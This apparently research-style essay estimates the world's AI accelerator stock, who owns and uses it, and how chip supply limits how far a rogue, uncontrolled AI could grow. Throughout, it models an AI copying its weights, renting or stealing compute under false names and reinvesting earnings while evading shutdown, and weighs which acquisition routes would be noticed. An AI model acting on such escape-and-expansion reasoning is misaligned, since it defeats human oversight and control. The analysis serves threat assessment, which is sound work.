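# Chip production and energy supply as limits on how far a rogue AI could expand

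## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own goals and that no person or organisation controls. Like any other AI, it needs chips to run on and electricity to power them. The world produces only so much of either, which limits how large a rogue AI can grow. The question is where that limit lies and whether it is low enough to be reassuring.

Suppose a copy of a capable model runs on machines that it has rented under a false name or broken into, and nobody looks for it. It does paid work online or steals, and spends the proceeds on more machines, which run more copies, which bring in more money. Since we assume the police don't stop it, the remaining limits on its growth are sold-out chips, higher prices for renting machines, and new data centres still waiting for a grid connection.

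The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, describes two ways a rogue AI could come about. Someone could build one on purpose, and once the method is generally accessible, one or a few people who want to do so would be enough. Developers could also build one unwittingly, if the system ended up with different goals from the ones they meant to give it. The origin makes little difference to calculations about chips, but the system's abilities matter more. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists these as acquiring computing resources, copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers, and adapting when people try to shut it down. Researchers call this combination autonomous replication and adaptation. Barnett adds that some systems with these abilities might spread widely and still be far from capable of large-scale harm.

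The Rogue Replication Timeline, a scenario in the tradition of *AI 2027*, describes rogue AIs growing exponentially from mid-2026 to about 100,000 running copies by November of that year, and to about a million in early 2027 after a stronger model leaks. About 70% of them try to earn income, much like the reinvesting AI described above. These figures belong to the scenario and are not measurements. But exponential growth of this kind continues until a scarce resource slows it, and accelerators and power are the obvious candidates.

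### Why people ask

Broadly, people can respond to a rogue AI by acting against it directly or by making society able to withstand whatever it does.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts possible responses to a rogue AI by severity. The most severe shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Even then, a contained system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices, and it can start again once the containment relaxes. Barnett points to a report from RAND, an American research organisation, that examines high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a global internet shutdown as ways to stop such a system. Barnett doubts that even these would be enough, partly because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

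If hunting down a rogue AI might mean losing a power grid, absorbing its attacks and not hunting it can look attractive. That goes only a little further than existing arguments for being ready to absorb attacks. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes AI resilience as work on the systems and infrastructure around the models, so that society can cope with dangerous capabilities when the models' safeguards fail. In *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system*, Nouri (2025) calls for defensive AI that fights back and complains that policymakers too often treat AI only as a threat to contain. Neither recommends leaving a rogue AI alone. Nor does Gruetzemacher, who wants resilience partly to keep containment possible and partly to reduce the harm from emergency shutdowns.

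Whether that step is sane depends heavily on how big the AI gets. An AI with a thousandth of the world's accelerators can run only so many hacking attempts and so many scams at once, and defenders with the other 999 thousandths can run a great deal of AI of their own against it. An AI with a third of the world's accelerators is another matter. So the absorbing strategy rests on a bet that the AI stays small, and scarce chips and scarce power are the main reason to think it would stay small without anyone making it. (Size isn't everything. Helping someone to make a pathogen might take very little hardware, and no shortage of chips would prevent it.)

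### What "unhunted" assumes

An unhunted AI is one that nobody is searching for or trying to shut down. This is a strong assumption for a real incident, and probably a false one over any long period. It is useful because it separates the limits set by chip and power supply from those set by pursuit, which discussions of rogue AI tend to conflate. If supply alone would hold the AI to a small share, pursuit is an additional safeguard. If it wouldn't, someone has to pursue the AI, and how much time they have becomes important.

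Under this assumption, no police force investigates the AI, cloud companies do not share lists of its accounts with each other, and no government denies computing power to buyers who might be fronts for it. The AI still faces the ordinary obstacles of doing business. It must pay its bills or lose its servers, a cloud company may ask for a passport, and a bank may block an odd payment. A security team that finds a strange program on its machines will still wipe them. This last case is borderline, but the AI counts as unhunted as long as the team is only cleaning up its own network, as it would after any intrusion, and nobody follows the trail to the other copies.

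Other buyers are also an obstacle, and may be the largest one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, thinks that on current trends a shortage of computing power is likely near, especially for long-running work by AI agents, and that it will raise the price of access to the best capabilities. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A rogue AI that wants more chips has to outbid companies like Anthropic, find capacity they have overlooked, or steal it.

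### Chips and how to count them

An accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Training changes a model's weights, while inference, which means running the model, uses them (SemiAnalysis, *AI inference*).

Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but then runs on a single cluster of only a few. To survive and earn money, a rogue AI needs only enough GPUs to run on, which it can acquire in small numbers in many places. Training a stronger successor from scratch takes a very large number of GPUs, and with present methods it is far easier if they are all in one place. Barnett expects the distinction between training and running to blur if researchers get better at spreading one training run over many small clusters, or if new methods eliminate the sharp split between the two.

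Because accelerators vary so much in strength, counting them one by one is nearly useless. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* computes it as

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of one H100).

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. The H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls for sale in China, counts as only about 0.15 H100e in Epoch AI's sales table.

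Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the unit an "imperfect proxy" because it is based on paper specifications. Chips rarely run at their peak because they spend time waiting for data, for each other, and sometimes for work. How long they wait depends on things the unit doesn't measure.

Memory is the most important of these for an AI trying to run copies of itself. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each count as one H100e, but the H100 has 80 GB of memory and the H200 has 141 GB, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The H200 also moves data in and out of that memory about 1.4 times as fast. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB. Holding 1 TB takes 13 H100e if the chips are H100s but only 8 H100e if they are H200s, not counting the memory needed to run the model. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives Amazon's Trainium2 about 66%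 of an H100's operations with a similar amount of memory, so one H100e of Trainium2 has roughly one and a half times the memory of an H100.

A model too large for one accelerator has to be split over several, which must exchange results constantly while it runs. Eight chips in one server do this much better than eight chips in eight cities, though both groups have the same H100e. This matters more for a rogue AI than for a cloud company, because a rogue AI may have to take its capacity in small amounts from many places.

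Recent evidence suggests that these distortions are large. Epoch AI has built an alternative measure that includes memory and communication between chips as well as raw operations. Its *AI chips* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100e would then understate how quickly room for running copies is growing. The unit also doesn't account for better software. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The width of that range mostly reflects how little is known, but even at the low end, a fixed stock of chips can do much more each year.

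H100e is still the best unit for measuring shares of the world's hardware, because existing counts of the hardware use it. Most of Epoch's sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so conclusions that depend on greater precision shouldn't be trusted.

An H100 is rated to draw 700 watts, but a data centre draws roughly twice the total rating of its accelerators, because the servers, the network and the building's own equipment (especially cooling) also need electricity. A thousand H100s therefore need about 1.4 megawatts at the site. Some published figures give the chips' rating, and others give the power the whole site needs.

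### What exists, what arrives and what one actor can reach

People often confuse three quantities when they argue about rogue AI. The stock is all the accelerator capacity in existence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts it at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the start of 2026. The flow is the capacity added each year. The reachable share is the part of the stock that the AI could come to control. The stock is the physical limit on how much capacity anyone could hold at a given time. The reachable share is bound to be smaller, because most of those chips are already in use and their users would notice if they lost them.

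A year's production makes up a much larger share of the existing stock in AI than in most industries. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, which means that two-thirds of the capacity in existence at the end of that year had been added during it. A rogue AI that took 1% of the world's capacity at the start of the year and added none would have held a third of 1% by the end. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A rogue AI would therefore still have to grow fast to keep its share.

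Suppose a rogue AI starts with 1,000 H100e, the world has 15 million, and the world's stock triples every year. If the AI doubles its holding every month, it would pass the entire world stock in about sixteen months. That is impossible, so something would have to stop it earlier. If it doubles every six months, or fourfold a year, it would need about 33 years. Neither case is a forecast, and no such rate could last for decades. But Epoch estimates that OpenAI grew roughly fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, with enormous funding and no need to hide. Whether a rogue AI ever comes near the physical ceiling therefore depends on whether it can grow much faster than the best-funded AI companies.

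The stock figures count chips that makers have delivered, some of which are not yet in use because installation can take weeks or months more. The figures also list chips by owner, who is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use to train and run their models, and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A rogue AI could also rent chips without owning any.

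This is also why the reachable share has to be worked out separately for each route. An AI that buys new accelerators competes for the flow, which is limited to what factories produce in a year. An AI that rents is limited to the part of the stock that owners offer for hire and other customers haven't already taken. An AI that steals computing time could in principle use the whole stock, but in practice it can use only machines with weak enough security, and only until their owners notice the extra load.

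The first question is how large a share of the world's accelerators and power an AI could come to hold if nobody were hunting it. The second is whether the limits on chips and power would stop it before or after it became hard to dislodge. It could become hard to dislodge because a search would miss some of its copies, because others could no longer stop it growing, or because it could replace its own chips and power supply. A ceiling at 1% of the world's hardware would be little help if the AI had become too scattered to root out at a thousandth of that, so the second question matters as much as the first.

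## How much AI hardware exists and who holds it

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold accelerators with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The January count was lower, at over 15 million, probably because Nvidia's revenue figures then ran only to October 2025. The newer estimate for sales through September 2025 is about 16 million.

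Not all of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, because chips take time to install. Makers also often record a sale when a chip reaches the server assembler, before it gets to a data centre. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took weeks. The industry sold around 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, so about 16 million were running at the end of the year if the whole delay from sale to use is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

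These figures are already old, but they can be roughly updated using Epoch AI's tracking of large data centres through satellite images and building permits. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that 86 sites held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. A longer list covers 99 sites, which together have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five largest sites run about 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt, and OpenAI's somewhat older fleet runs about 0.9 million. At those rates, the 99 sites hold 14 to 17 million H100e. If that is 45% to 50% of the total, the world was running 28 to 38 million in autumn 2026. Extending the growth of 2025, when the stock tripled, gives about 35 million after a one-quarter delay. A reasonable guess is therefore that 30 to 40 million are running now, though the breakdowns by owner and by user stop at the end of 2025.

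*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. A July 2026 *New York Times* article, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, reports that the number of chips is doubling more slowly, about every nine months. Both figures can be right because new chips are more powerful than old ones, so capacity can grow faster than the number of chips.

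Epoch AI expects the stock of AI computing capacity to grow two- to threefold in 2026. Hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest data-centre owners) are raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and a dollar buys about 30% more computing capacity each year. Together, these rates imply 2.2-fold growth, but in 2025 spending also grew by about 70% and the stock tripled. Growth of between 2.2-fold and threefold would bring the total sold to between 44 and 60 million H100e by the end of 2026. The total is unlikely to be much higher, because chip factories can't expand quickly.

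A separate estimate, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, put the stock at 10 million H100e around the start of 2025, when it was written, and projected that it would grow 2.25-fold a year. That implies about 22 million a year later, close to the 20 million above, but the agreement is partly luck. A stock that tripled to 20 million during 2025 must have started the year at about 7 million, so the forecast's starting figure was too high and its growth rate too low.

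### How the count works

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many accelerators it sells, and it accounts for over 13 million of the 20 million H100e. It does publish its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, which came to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly on the basis of what Nvidia has told investors, and divides by an estimated price:

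chips of one model sold = (hardware revenue × that model's share of revenue) ÷ average price per chip

The main weakness of this method is its reliance on chip prices. An H100 cost an estimated $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024, and using a price 10% too high makes the chip count about 9% too low. To account for this uncertainty, the researchers run a Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, compute the number of chips, and repeat many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the interval.

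Nvidia has provided one good check on Epoch AI's model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. These figures are close, but the check isn't wholly independent. After Epoch AI fixed a coding error, the model gave more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its assumed prices slightly, and the total barely changed.

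Estimating the number of Google's TPUs takes more steps. Google buys them through Broadcom, a chip designer that had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Around 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Google probably paid most of it, about $12 billion. To convert this spending into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of making it (processor, memory, packaging and the rest). This gives about $12,000 for the TPUv7. One research firm thinks the price is nearer $8,000, in which case the same money would have bought 50% more chips.

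The largest error so far was in the estimate for Amazon. In January the researchers estimated, largely from the size of its data centres, that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million. The difference of 1.1 million chips is equivalent to about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world stock, so it changes the total little. The same is true of the uncertainty about Huawei, whose output in 2025 is estimated at anywhere from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. The data are best for Nvidia, which dominates the total, so the total is probably more reliable than most of the company estimates within it.

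### Who owns the chips

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google, the largest owner, had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e to TPUs, so Google depends much less on Nvidia than the others do.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of stock |
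|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 6.9 million | 35% |
| Chinese companies | about 1.16 million | 6% |
| Everyone else | about 4.6 million | 23% |

The rows for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle and for everyone else come from subtraction, so they include the errors in all the other rows. "Everyone else" includes specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and a large remainder that Epoch AI labels "Other" and doesn't break down. This remainder is important to the question of a rogue AI because it contains the least-studied owners.

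Chinese companies owned about 244,000 H100e at the beginning of 2024. Their holding grew nearly fivefold over the next two years, but their share of the world's stock fell. The table counts chips by owner rather than location, so capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad is listed under the foreign owner.

Ownership here means practical control, not legal title. Outside investors own part of some data centres, and others are collateral for loans. The chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent count as belonging to their cloud providers.

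### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much AI hardware five leading developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column divides each median estimate by 16 million H100 equivalents (H100e), the amount running if chips take one quarter to install.

| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of running stock |
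|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The quality of these estimates varies. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips using the mix of models that Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, gives almost the same answer. Anthropic's figure starts from an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI, a competitor, gave its investors in a memo. That estimate fits poorly with Anthropic's reported cloud bill, which was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google may explain part of the gap. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide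 because outsiders don't know how much of the parent company's hardware goes to its AI lab rather than to advertising or, in Google's case, to cloud customers.

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e. If installation takes one quarter, that was 38% of the running stock, which fits Epoch AI's conclusion in May 2026 that they probably used less than half of it. If installation takes two quarters, only 12 million H100e were running and the five had about 51%.

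Meta uses some of the remaining AI chips to rank posts and advertisements in its feeds, with large models built much like language models. Smaller developers use some to train their own systems. Other chips run models whose weights anyone can download, or are used in AI for video, speech, robotics and biology. Nobody has published a full breakdown, so no one can say how many of these chips sit idle.

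OpenAI and Anthropic are also taking a growing share of the world's AI computing capacity. If the two had 20% of it and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. These figures are only illustrative, and Epoch AI doubts that chip makers and cloud companies could support such growth for long. Still, the example suggests buyers with enormous budgets will compete for much of the capacity that leading developers don't yet use.

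### Hardware outside the count

Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, although by one estimate more than 100,000 were shipped in 2024. The world total should already include them, because Nvidia must have sold them to someone before they were smuggled, but it would list them under the wrong owner.

Epoch AI's count leaves out unsold chips in a maker's warehouse until somebody buys them. It also leaves out accelerators that Nvidia sold before 2022, Google before 2023 and the other makers before 2024. It overcounts by not subtracting chips that have worn out or been scrapped. Neither the missing early sales nor the retired chips can cause a large error, because at growth of 3.3-fold a year, everything in existence at the end of 2022 would make up only about 3% of the stock three years later.

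Several smaller designers are missing too. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of accelerators of its own design, Microsoft has some, and Intel and a few start-ups sell others. Epoch AI thinks these chips together make up less than 10% of the world's capacity. Most of Meta's are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power, and in 2024 Intel missed a sales target of only $500 million for its accelerators.

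Consumer gaming graphics cards are the most serious omission, because nobody can rule out that they add several million H100e. Epoch AI gives no count of them and argues that they matter little, since data-centre products have brought in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years. But revenue is a weak guide to computing capacity. A data-centre chip's price includes expensive memory and connections that a gaming card lacks, so a dollar spent on gaming cards probably buys more raw operations.

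The main count leaves out Nvidia's products other than data-centre chips, and the size of this gap depends heavily on how much computing power they give per dollar. If they gave the same amount as the data-centre chips, they would add about 1.4 million H100e, a ninth of Nvidia's 13 million. At five times as much, they would add about 7 million, more than a third of the stock in the main count. The fivefold figure is an assumption, and no sound estimate is available. Even at the high end, this computing power would be spread across millions of separate cards in homes and offices, most with too little memory to hold a large model, so it can't simply be added to the total for data centres.

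### From percentages to chips

Discussions of a rogue AI's size usually use percentages, which are hard to picture, so the table converts some of them. The last column uses a rough guess of 30 to 40 million H100e running in autumn 2026.

| Share | Of 20 million sold (end of 2025) | Of 12–16 million running (end of 2025) | Of 30–40 million running (autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,200–1,600 | 3,000–4,000 |
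| 1% | 200,000 | 120,000–160,000 | 300,000–400,000 |
| 5% | 1 million | 600,000–800,000 | 1.5–2 million |

A ten-thousandth of the stock, or 2,000 H100e, would fit in one room. Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5 H100e and usually comes in racks of 72, so 2,000 H100e would fill about eleven racks.

One percent of the total is about as much as a large company holds. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic, already one of the world's leading developers, was using about 209,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2024. But a single deal can transfer the use of this much hardware. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100e.

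At the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab had about a million H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 5% of the world's AI hardware. In autumn 2026, holding 5% would take at least as much hardware as the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at 1.475 million H100e.

Ownership is so concentrated that no AI could hold a third of the world's accelerators without using machines that belong to at least one of the five hyperscalers. A third would be about 6.7 million H100e, which is more than everyone else owns, Chinese firms included. An AI that wanted 5% of the stock and avoided the hyperscalers would need the equivalent of more than a fifth of the roughly 4.6 million H100e owned outside those five companies and China.

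Four of the five rent out machines, so outsiders can use their hardware. But a customer with 5% of the world's capacity would rank alongside the five developers in the table of users. Even if nobody were hunting an AI of that size, it could hardly go unnoticed, because sales staff would know the account and the provider would plan new buildings around it.

Concentration could also help an AI that gained enough access to one of these companies to control how it assigns its machines. Google alone holds a quarter of the stock. But the company could cut off all the machines the AI was using at once, and it would have good reason to investigate, because the AI would be displacing the company's own work and that of paying customers.

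For an AI that needs only a few thousand chips, the hyperscalers' rising share matters less than the absolute amount of hardware that others own. The share owned by everyone outside the five companies fell from 37% in early 2024 to 29% at the end of 2025, but the total stock grew enough that this share rose from roughly 1 million H100e to nearly 6 million.

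## How fast chip factories can add to the stock

Most of the accelerators that a rogue AI could control two years from now have not been built yet. How many get built depends on a few factories that cannot raise output quickly, even for customers willing to pay far more.

### From wafer to accelerator

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators and leave the manufacturing to other companies. Each accelerator needs a processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaged together. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the processors by printing them on silicon discs called wafers, which it cuts into separate dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking memory dies. HBM is the most expensive part of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The memory makers ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a packaging process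 called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate).

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before, when the HBM must be ready. If installation in a data centre then takes three months, the chip starts running about seven months after its processor dies are made. The accelerators that will start running next spring are therefore already in the factories, and no amount of money will add many more.

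The three parts were not equally scarce in 2025. Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. It first estimated the supply of each part, dividing TSMC's revenue by wafer prices to get 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers and taking the size of the HBM market from Micron's public estimates. It then used chip sales to estimate how much of each part the designers needed. The HBM figure is less certain than the CoWoS figure. In around 5% of Epoch AI's simulations, the four designers used more HBM than the whole world made, which is impossible, while this almost never happened for CoWoS.

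Phone and computer makers were using most of the advanced wafers, so AI companies could get more by outbidding them. AI companies were already using nearly all of the CoWoS capacity, so CoWoS output could grow only as fast as TSMC and its partners built new packaging lines.

### The shortage moves to 3-nanometre wafers

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers supply only to the end of 2025. In March 2026, Chiam, Xie and Wang of the research firm SemiAnalysis argued in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that processor wafers had become the main bottleneck and that the packaging constraint was easing.

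This happened because the main chip designers all moved to the same production lines at about the same time. Those lines run TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, which was first used mostly for phone and computer chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use an older process, but its next generation, Rubin, uses N3, as do Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, including the ordinary processors and networking chips that sit beside the accelerators, and project that this will rise to 86% in 2027.

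TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at around 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100% since late that year, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. (TSMC gets above 100% partly by postponing maintenance.) In November 2025 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand for its advanced processes was about three times what it could make. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, two of its biggest customers. It is hard to imagine TSMC finding room for a front company with no track record.

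In October 2026, TSMC's management still described demand for AI chips as far above what it could supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026).

AI companies can still take some wafers from phones. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would make about 1.5 million extra TPUv7s, if there were also enough memory and packaging. That is nearly 3.5 million H100e, or about a tenth of the AI computing capacity running in autumn 2026. But this source of growth is running out, because once AI takes 86% of N3, taking every remaining wafer would increase its supply by only about a sixth.

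### Memory, packaging and lithography

Memory makers can switch production from ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, to HBM. But HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit, and Chiam and colleagues expect that to approach four times with the generation arriving in 2026. Each new generation of accelerators also carries more memory. Rubin has 50% more than Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, should have about four times as much as Rubin.

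Chiam and colleagues calculate that if expensive memory cut sales of phones, computers and other consumer devices by a quarter, the memory freed would equal nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM. But if HBM takes three to four times the wafer area for the same amount of memory, those wafers would meet only 20% to 27% of that demand. They expect sales to fall by only 10% to 15%, and think memory makers have already planned for this.

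Memory makers also have less reason to switch production to HBM now, because ordinary memory earns margins at least as good as HBM's. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose by over 600% in 2025. The chief executive of SK Hynix, which makes memory, has said that the shortage could last until 2030, though he benefits if customers believe him and sign long contracts. But memory makers did cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, so fewer new factories are ready to open now.

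Packaging capacity has grown much faster. Industry estimates that Epoch AI uses put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives 120,000 to 140,000 for 2026, and other packaging companies bring the industry's total close to 200,000. Investors quoted in the Taiwanese press expected the gap between supply and demand to halve by the end of the year.

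TSMC's packaging capacity has grown roughly ninefold in three years, and an AI company that is short of packaging can sometimes turn to Intel or other suppliers. Even so, analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a shortage of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC considers the N3 shortage when planning its packaging capacity, since extra packaging lines are useless without processors to package.

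TSMC and the memory makers depend on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto the wafer. At present, the tightest limit seems to be a shortage of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where the machines stand, according to both CNAS and Chiam et al. If the chip makers finish all the halls they are now building, ASML's output could become the limit instead.

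### How long new capacity takes

A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, according to CNAS. Output in 2026 therefore depends largely on how much TSMC and the memory makers invested a few years earlier, when they were cautious. They had expanded after the pandemic to meet orders that turned out to be inflated, because customers had ordered the same chips twice to secure supply. TSMC's capital spending was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though orders for AI chips were soaring after ChatGPT's release. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real.

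TSMC is now building as fast as it can. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's October 2026 earnings call, lists nearly 25 construction projects worldwide and capital spending of $60 to $64 billion for the year. TSMC has finished constructing its second Arizona factory, is installing the equipment, and plans to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. It also announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, due in the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, quicker than CNAS's range, though TSMC may well have begun preparing before it told investors.

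TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process will relieve some of the pressure on N3. 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the same call, reports that TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. But CNAS reports that customers have already booked the 2-nanometre lines through 2028, and that they have booked all the capacity of TSMC's planned fourth factory in Arizona before construction has started.

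Even if TSMC agreed in autumn 2026 to build a factory for a new customer, and built it as quickly as the one in Tainan, the first accelerators would not be running until late 2028. An AI building its own factories would face the same delays and would also have to find the equipment and engineers.

### Forecasts and what happened

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, projected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. (The first figure reflects growth only from March 2025.) Its growth rate was 2.25-fold a year, because each year makers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area and each unit of area would do 1.35 times as much computing.

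By the end of 2025, chip factories had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s (H100e), around 4 million of them in the last quarter. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continues, sales will add about 29 million H100e in 2026, bringing the total to about 49 million, and about 73 million in 2027, bringing it above 120 million. For the total to reach only 100 million by the end of 2027, sales that year would have to be about 1.75 times those of 2026.

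The wafer shortage has not stopped this growth. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That was twice as much as in the previous quarter and half of what the whole industry sold in the last quarter of 2025. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. A wafer shortage therefore limits computing capacity less than one might expect, because designers keep getting more computing power from each wafer.

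There are some signs that growth is slowing to less than 2.5-fold, but Epoch AI doesn't find the slowdown statistically significant and suggests it may only be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips ship in large numbers.

The forecast was wrong about which part would run short. It predicted that packaging and HBM would limit production through 2027 and that wafers were very unlikely to. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's combined 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre output in 2023, so even if their use doubled every year, their share should stay below about 40% in 2027. Doubling 3% twice gives 12% for 2025, which matches Epoch AI's later estimate. But the forecast counted the two processes together, and in 2026 the designers crowded into the newer 3-nanometre process.

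The mistake makes any growth rate for the years after 2027 very uncertain. The same forecast predicted that growth in chip production would fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year once wafers became the limit. With chips also improving 1.35-fold a year, the computing capacity added each year would then be about 1.7 times the previous year's. Wafers ran short earlier than predicted, so the slowdown could come earlier too, though TSMC's building programme makes this less likely.

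### What growth does to a fixed holding

When the stock multiplies by a factor g in a year, the chips that existed at the start make up only 1/g of it at the end. At 3.3-fold growth, Epoch AI's average since 2022, that is about 30%, and the other 70% of the stock is less than a year old. An actor that keeps its chips and receives a fraction f of the year's new ones ends the year with

new share = (old share ÷ g) + f × (1 − 1/g).

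If it receives no new chips, f is zero and its share shrinks by a factor of g each year. The table shows the result for the average growth rate since 2022, the recent rate of 2.5, and the rate of 1.7 that might follow if wafer supply limits production.

| Yearly growth of the stock | Part of the stock under a year old | Share kept after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
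| 3.3-fold | 70% | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 1.7-fold | 41% | 59% | 35% | 20% |

A rogue AI with 350,000 H100e would hold 1% of a stock of 35 million. If it got no more chips and the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, its share would fall to 0.4% after one year and 0.16% after two. It could still run at least as many copies of itself as before, because it would have the same number of chips. The smaller share would mean that it had less computing power relative to everyone else, including those who might have to defend themselves against it. It would not show that the AI had become easier to find or remove.

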